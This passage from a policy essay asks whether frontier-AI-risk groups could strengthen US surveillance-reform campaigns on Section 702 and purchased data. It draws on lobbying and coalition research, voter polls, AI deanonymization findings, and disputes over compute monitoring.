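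Forecasting matters because a surveillance law may stay in force for years while AI keeps improving. Lermen and colleagues estimated that their method would still find about 35% of Reddit users in a pool of a million, at 90% precision, though they warned of large margins of error. Their forecast accounts for more data but not for better models. Lawmakers also need to know how much a profile that costs $3 today will cost when the law is next up for renewal. Predicting AI capabilities is a central concern of the frontier-risk field, but its groups' visible contributions to the surveillance campaigns have been letters and op-eds.

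Model testing is the easiest of the scarce skills to supply, because frontier-risk groups can pay for it even if they lack the skill themselves. The obvious project would measure what current models can infer from the kinds of records that brokers sell. The attorneys general cite a 2023 study in which Duke University researchers found private information about US military personnel on sale for as little as 12 cents per record. At that price, 10,000 records would cost $1,200. Running the agent in Lermen's experiments cost less than $2,000. The researchers' time would cost more, and the harder problem would be studying real people's records without exposing them. Lermen and colleagues mostly avoided that problem by using people who had already identified themselves, but the people in a broker's files have not agreed to be identified.

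## Coalition studies and polls: do new allies bring new support?

Even a frontier-risk group with no research to offer could help a surveillance campaign by bringing supporters lawmakers have not heard from. Several political scientists have found that coalitions with more varied members win more often, at least in some settings, but it is much harder to show that the extra allies caused the wins.

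### What winning coalitions have in common

*Lobbying and policy change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009), the most extensive study of American lobbying, followed a random sample of 98 federal policy issues from 1999 to 2002. It reported that 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy. The side with more high-level government officials won 78% of the time, while the side with more campaign contributions won 50% of the time. *Partners in Advocacy* (Mahoney and Baumgartner, 2015) cites both figures and uses the same data to examine what leads officials to actively advocate for a cause.

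According to *Does Money Buy Power?*, the two sides had fairly even resources on most issues because citizen groups with small budgets often teamed up with richer businesses and professional associations. This may be why money mattered so little.

The 78% figure is discouraging for the surveillance campaigns, because presidents of both parties have wanted to renew Section 702. An ally who could recruit a cabinet member or a committee chairman would help more than another donor. But Mahoney and Baumgartner expected officials to avoid leading on issues that draw heavy news coverage and partisan conflict, and the fight over Bill Pulte drew both.

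Geoff Lorenz, a political scientist at the University of Nebraska, studied an earlier stage, when a congressional committee decides whether to work on a bill. He used interest groups' public positions on more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014, and summarized the results in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. Committees were more likely to take up bills whose supporters came from many different industries and causes. Larger coalitions did worse than smaller ones, other things being equal, and campaign contributions made no detectable difference.

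Lorenz's explanation is that committee chairs have little time and use the variety of a bill's supporters as a sign that it could pass. Robin Phinney's book on diverse alliances in American social policy offers another reason: groups with different interests are more persuasive when they agree. Lorenz also found that variety mattered more when the two parties shared control of the government. An unusual ally may therefore help more when the president faces a Congress led by the other party.

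Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, studied 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Coalitions with a wider mix of interests got more of what they wanted than narrower ones on issues that attracted many lobbyists, but less on issues that attracted few. Junk argues that policymakers care more about broad support when many groups are watching, and that members of a mixed coalition work harder to overcome their differences when outside pressure is high. Section 702 attracts many lobbyists, so a varied coalition should help there.

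Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, examined comments that organizations signed together on nearly 350 federal rules. Agencies favored recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organizations, but bipartisan coalitions had no such advantage. Coalitions had more influence on issues that drew little public attention, whereas Junk found that variety helped more on prominent issues. This may be because agency staff choosing the details of a rule have less reason than elected politicians to worry about public attention.

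Technical knowledge seems to help with regulations too. Dodyk (2024), in *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions*, recounts an earlier study of federal rules in which Nelson and Yackee found that coalitions were influential when their members agreed and some could supply technical information. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, analyzed more than 1,500 regulations that the White House budget office reviewed before publication, and found that lobbying was associated with changes during the review. These results are more encouraging for frontier-risk groups than the congressional ones, because an agency writing rules for its own use of AI might need to know how a model works.

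Where researchers can estimate the effect of each additional supporting group, it is small. In California's legislature, each one raised the odds that a bill would pass by about 1% to 3% between 1997 and 2018. If three more groups had the same effect on a bill that was equally likely to pass or fail, its chance of passing would rise from 50% to between 50.7% and 52.2%. This is an upper estimate of the effect of three average endorsements, since groups also tend to endorse bills that are doing well.

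### Why groups join campaigns that are already winning

An invented example shows how misleading these comparisons can be. Suppose there are 100 bills, of which 50 have an 80% chance of passing and 50 have a 20% chance, whoever supports them. Varied coalitions back 40 of the strong bills and 10 of the weak ones, and other coalitions back the rest. On average, the varied coalitions will win 34 of their 50 bills (68%) and the others will win 16 of theirs (32%). A researcher who couldn't tell strong bills from weak ones would see a 36-point advantage for varied coalitions, even though variety had no effect.

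Groups have good reasons to favor causes that look likely to win, since lobbyists have limited time and a victory is something to show donors. Heaney and Leifeld, in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, argue that groups may contribute more to a bipartisan coalition if they take bipartisanship as a sign that the coalition will succeed. According to Mahoney and Baumgartner, officials also favor likely winners when they decide which causes to lead, so part of the 78% may come from officials choosing the stronger side.

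The bias can also make coalitions look less effective than they are. Groups look for allies when they face powerful opponents, which makes coalitions more common in the hardest fights. This may be why some early studies found that coalitions did no better than groups lobbying separately, or did worse.

The research designs deal with only part of the problem. Baumgartner and colleagues chose their issues at random, so they did not study only famous fights, but the lobbyists and officials still chose their own sides. Lorenz compared bills while controlling for other measured factors, but he could not measure everything that makes a bill promising. His data also covered only about a fifth of the bills in Congress, mostly the more prominent ones. Haeder and Yackee used a selection model, which estimates both how cases enter the sample and what happens to them. It can correct for some of the bias,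 but only if the researchers model the first step correctly.

*Informational Lobbying*, a review of lobbying research, describes the evidence as considerably worse than in other fields. It assigns 85% confidence to the claim that supplying information to lawmakers can change policy, but only 60% to the claim that having more groups or money on one side affects the outcome. So there is decent reason to think that lobbying works, but much weaker reason to think that adding another signatory to a letter helps.

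### Popular issues and quiet ones

If groups follow each other, a few issues will attract many groups and most will attract few. Baumgartner and Leech (2001), in *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons*, found this pattern in a random sample of 137 issues from about 19,000 federal lobbying reports from 1996. The median issue involved 15 interest groups, but eight issues involved more than 300 each. The top 5% of issues accounted for more than 45% of the lobbying, and the bottom half for less than 3%. Hug and Jourdain, in *Explaining Policy Bandwagons with Markov Models*, point to a similar pattern in 1,691 Scottish government consultations.

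Part of the explanation is that big bills affect more people. But lobbyists also spend much of their time watching each other, and when an issue appears to be advancing, groups that would otherwise have ignored it join in. One labor union had half its lobbying staff on a single China trade issue for more than a year, although hundreds of other issues concerned it.

Virginia Gray and David Lowery borrowed from ecology and reached a different prediction. They treated interest groups somewhat like species that depend on limited resources, such as members, and expected groups to move into niches with less competition. By this theory, a new group with its own donors and subject would look for work no other group is doing. Baumgartner and Leech add that a group may have substantial influence when it lobbies alone for a few lines of text, but may struggle to have any when it is one of hundreds.

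The newcomers joined the debate over Section 702, which already attracted many groups. The March 19 letter alone had nearly nine times as many signers as the median issue had lobbying groups, although signing a letter takes less effort than registering to lobby. The government's policy on purchased data and the rules for counting AI-assisted searches of Section 702 data would be less crowded issues.

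Nonprofits seldom work on quiet issues. Baumgartner and Leech counted 41 organizations on the 32 issues that involved only one or two organizations, and just one of the 41 was a nonprofit or citizen group. Such issues bring little publicity, so it is hard to raise money for them. A frontier-risk group with an endowment, such as FLI, can better afford to work on them than a group that depends on small donations. It would still have to choose carefully, since an issue can be quiet because everyone else has concluded it is hopeless.

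### Which allies would be new

Conservatives already campaign for surveillance reform. Americans for Prosperity (2026), a conservative advocacy group that claims more than 3 million members, wrote to the House on April 10 to demand a warrant rule for backdoor searches and an end to the data broker loophole. It also asked Congress to undo a 2024 change that widened the range of businesses the government can order to help with surveillance. ARI asked for less in its coalition letters two months later. Libertarian lawyers and Republican governors are also fighting license plate readers, so a newcomer adds little just by making a coalition bipartisan.

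The established campaigns have fewer ties to some other kinds of ally:

| Possible ally | Already involved | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Americans for Prosperity, Cato, the Institute for Justice | Family groups that work with Encode on AI |
| Religious groups | Catholic sisters, on Section 702; Catholic theologians, for Anthropic | Congregations in the districts of undecided members |
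| AI engineers | Employees of OpenAI and Google, for Anthropic | Engineers who explain to Congress what AI could do with purchased data |
| National security experts | Former secretaries of the armed services, for Anthropic | Former intelligence officials who favor a warrant rule |
| People worried mainly about AI | Three frontier-risk groups, on the March letter | Supporters who call or visit their representatives |

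Conservative family groups are probably the best prospect for Encode, because it has already worked with them. They could reach Republican members who care about children and technology but rarely listen to civil liberties lawyers. But these groups may not agree, since wanting stricter rules for AI companies doesn't commit them to wanting stricter rules for the FBI.

Religious groups have a direct interest in the data broker loophole. The Foundation for American Innovation describes a California county that used purchased location data to count the people attending services at a church, precisely enough to tell which buildings on the property they visited. A pastor could explain why this matters without knowing anything about AI. But the established campaigns can approach churches too, so a frontier-risk group would add something only where it had contacts those campaigns lacked.

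National security experts could make the biggest difference, because the main argument against a warrant rule is that it would endanger the country. The former service secretaries who defended Anthropic were objecting to how the Pentagon had treated a supplier, and they might well support Section 702 as it stands. ARI may be able to find others. Its co-founder Brad Carson was a congressman and under secretary of the Army, so he may know former officials who would not talk to the ACLU.

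By Lorenz's measure, the diverse signers of the Alliance for Secure AI's letter on the Pentagon dispute are more valuable than three organizations similar to one another. They would be more valuable still if members of the libertarian youth group had then contacted their own representatives about the data broker loophole.

### What the polls measure

The most relevant poll comes from one of the campaigners, Demand Progress, which announced the results in *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026). Data for Progress surveyed 1,251 likely voters online on March 6–8, 2026. Only 12% wanted Congress to renew Section 702 without reforms, 37% did not want it renewed at all, and 37% would accept renewal only with limits on buying personal data. The remaining 14% presumably weren't sure.

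Republicans were less hostile to the program than Democrats, but only 17% of them supported it unchanged, compared with 9% of Democrats and 8% of independents. The margin of sampling error is about three percentage points, much too small to turn 12% into a majority.

The poll's wording matters more than its random error. Demand Progress describes the first option as renewing the government's authority "to conduct certain surveillance and monitoring activities". Voters who heard this might not have realized that the program targets foreigners abroad, and they might have answered differently after hearing about a foiled terrorist attack. The reform option was a limit on data purchases, so the poll doesn't show how many voters want a warrant rule for backdoor searches.

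Of the same voters, 66% opposed letting the government force AI companies to grant unrestricted access for analyzing Americans' personal data, including 52% of Republicans. A smaller majority, 53%, opposed forcing the companies to grant unrestricted access for military operations. This suggests that the surveillance limit is the easier of Anthropic's two limits to defend in public. It does not show whether mentioning AI makes people more opposed to surveillance, because no comparable group answered the surveillance question with AI left out.

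*The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) cites a 2023 Pew Research Center poll in which 71% of Americans were concerned about how the government used their data. Most people held this opinion before the Pentagon dispute, so new allies can't take credit for it.

Polls about AI suggest that frontier-risk groups could gain more public support from surveillance campaigns than they would bring to them. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that mass surveillance ranks fairly high among the public's worries about AI. Existential risk came last in every demographic group in a 2025 poll by Seismic, an organization that studies public attitudes to AI. FLI would therefore gain a popular issue by campaigning against AI surveillance, but the ACLU would not gain one by taking up existential risk, FLI's main concern.

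### From agreement to action

Public opinion had limited influence on the House. Seven weeks after the Demand Progress poll, 55% of the members who voted supported the three-year renewal. The bill contained some reforms, so it didn't exactly match the option that only 12% of voters wanted, but it lacked the limits on data purchases that 37% had made a condition of renewal.

The same Pew poll helps explain the gap, since 61% of respondents doubted that anything they did about the use of their data would make a difference. For those people, another warning about surveillance would be less useful than evidence that campaigning can work, such as the League City vote against license plate cameras.

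Frontier-risk groups would need many active supporters to add much pressure. The ACLU Foundation counts about 1.4 million supporters. If 1% of them contacted Congress, that would be 14,000 people. To match that number, nearly half of the 30,000 people who signed FLI's 2023 letter would have to contact Congress too, and many of them don't live in the United States. According to Transformer, a March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

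Even large numbers of supporters may not persuade officials directly. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns on federal agency rules, found little evidence that these campaigns directly raised a coalition's chance of success. But members of Congress were more likely to get involved when groups mobilized the public, and coalitions with more legislators on their side did better. Those legislators disproportionately sided with business. The study also has the selection problem, since organizers may decide whether to run a pressure campaign based on their chances of winning.

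An experiment could avoid that problem by randomly assigning the arguments people read. One group of voters could read a standard privacy argument for closing the data broker loophole, and another could read the same argument with Simon Lermen's results on how well AI identifies anonymous users. The researchers could also vary the messenger, attributing the argument to the ACLU for some voters and to an AI engineer or a retired general for others. They should then offer everyone a chance to write to their representative, because many people who agree with a statement will do nothing about it.

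No published experiment seems to have tested this for surveillance, though one would not be expensive to run. Splitting a sample as large as Demand Progress's in half would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about eight percentage points. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 3,100 people. Frontier-risk groups have money for polling, and the whole coalition could use the result to decide whether to give the AI argument more space.

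Congressional staff would be harder to recruit but more informative. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) describes an experiment in which Washington staffers took part in a simulation of health-policy lobbying, with coalitions that were either credible or not. It was based on the theory that busy staffers judge a coalition's credibility instead of working through its arguments. If that is right, an AI specialist could help even without new arguments, but only if staffers see AI specialists as credible on surveillance. A similar simulation could test whether they do.

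### Doubts about a broad coalition

Anton Leicht, who researches and writes about AI policy, has argued against turning AI safety into a popular movement. He thinks the field's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both. In a September 2025 post quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he predicted that such a movement would "muddy the policy conversation through untractable or misguided proposals." He also worries that issues that draw crowds, such as data centers and child safety, would displace existential risk in the resulting laws.

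Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that Congress will pass laws on AI regardless, and that the organized groups that show up will shape them. He thinks surveillance and job losses stem from the same problem that worries people concerned about existential risk, which is that a few unaccountable people are gaining enormous power. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, points to the climate movement, whose groups disagree about a lot but share the goal of limiting warming. She thinks AI groups might find a common aim if they met regularly, though many others doubt it.

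Leicht's objection applies less to a surveillance campaign than to a general movement about AI. A coalition for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act has a written bill, so its members don't have to agree on data centers or superintelligence. Established groups have already worked out the legal details. The bill is also unlikely to crowd existential risk out of an AI safety law, since it amends a different body of law.

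His point about attention still applies, since a lobbyist who spends a meeting on Section 702 has less time for frontier AI legislation. Joining the fight is also politically risky, because it became partly a dispute about Trump's choice of Pulte. A frontier-risk group that needs Republican votes for an AI bill might not want to attack the president's nominees. It could limit this risk by working with conservative allies on the data broker loophole and staying out of disputes over appointments.

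Joining a coalition could also make the newcomers' research less trustworthy, as Dodyk shows with a mathematical model. In the model, two groups can each test whether a policy proposal is good and choose whether to show a policymaker the result. In Dodyk's example, the proposal starts with a 25% chance of being good. One favorable test raises this to 60%, one unfavorable test lowers it to 10%, and one of each brings it to 33%.

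Suppose a policymaker will accept a proposal only if it is more likely than not to be good. Two groups that form a coalition can show her a favorable test and hide an unfavorable one, and she can't tell whether the second test went badly or never happened. Knowing only that at least one of two tests was favorable, she would put the chance that the proposal is good at 51% and accept it. Groups lobbying for separate proposals compete with each other, which gives them a stronger reason to reveal what they found. When the policymaker needs more evidence before acting, coalitions in the model combine their information instead, and she benefits.

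A study might produce a result unfavorable to a surveillance campaign, such as that an AI system makes too many mistakes to identify people reliably from purchased data. Some campaigners would rather not publicize that, although wrong identifications are also dangerous. A frontier-risk group could protect its credibility by paying outside researchers and promising in advance to publish whatever they find.

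### Distrust over monitoring

Some civil libertarians may wonder whether frontier-risk groups oppose surveillance at all. One source of suspicion is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought existential risk from AI to a wide audience. He argued that if some future technology let almost anyone kill millions of people, civilization might survive only with extremely effective policing, possibly including constant surveillance of everyone. As an example, he described a wearable "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, which AI would monitor for signs of someone making such a weapon.

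Bostrom was not proposing to build this system now, nor did he claim to know that such a technology exists, and he recognized that the system could make tyranny easier. But the ACLU is unlikely to accept universal surveillance even as a conditional last resort. A frontier-risk group whose staff find his argument persuasive has a real disagreement with its allies, even if they all support the same bill today.

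Proposals to monitor computing are a more immediate source of conflict. Training the most powerful AI models takes huge numbers of specialized chips, so governments could look for dangerous projects by tracking chip sales and requiring cloud companies to report their largest customers. In 2023 FLI recommended regulating access to computing power. A privacy lawyer might see such monitoring as another program in which companies hand customer records to the government.

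Supporters reply that the rules would cover a small number of companies with enormous data centers, not people's messages or movements. The government could learn that a company is training a very large model without reading any user's data, and knowing where 100,000 chips are would give an official no power over ordinary citizens.

The weakness in this reply is that AI developers keep getting the same ability from less computing. If a dangerous model eventually needs only a few chips, a rule aimed at giant data centers won't cover it, and officials may ask to monitor smaller and smaller users. Supporters can answer that controlling the few largest developers early gives everyone more time to prepare defenses, which might avoid the need for broader monitoring later. Whether that is true depends on how quickly the computing needed for dangerous abilities falls, and the two sides are likely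 to disagree about that for years.

Some of the distrust of effective altruism also extends to frontier-risk groups. Transformer quotes a former Biden official who told Politico that people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil." In a survey of AI safety experts, the AI researcher Richard Ngo warned that outsiders find it hard to trust a movement's stated motives when its actions look like a deliberate pursuit of power. Ngo's warning is awkward for groups that say they want to prevent the concentration of power but have often worked through private meetings.

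So far, distrust of frontier-risk groups hasn't kept them out of the surveillance campaigns. Demand Progress named FLI in its press release about the March letter. The distrust would matter more if one of these groups wanted to lead a coalition or see its private strategy. Such a group could make itself easier to trust by publishing the limits it would accept on computing rules, such as a threshold high enough to exclude individuals and a warrant requirement for anything a customer stores or writes.
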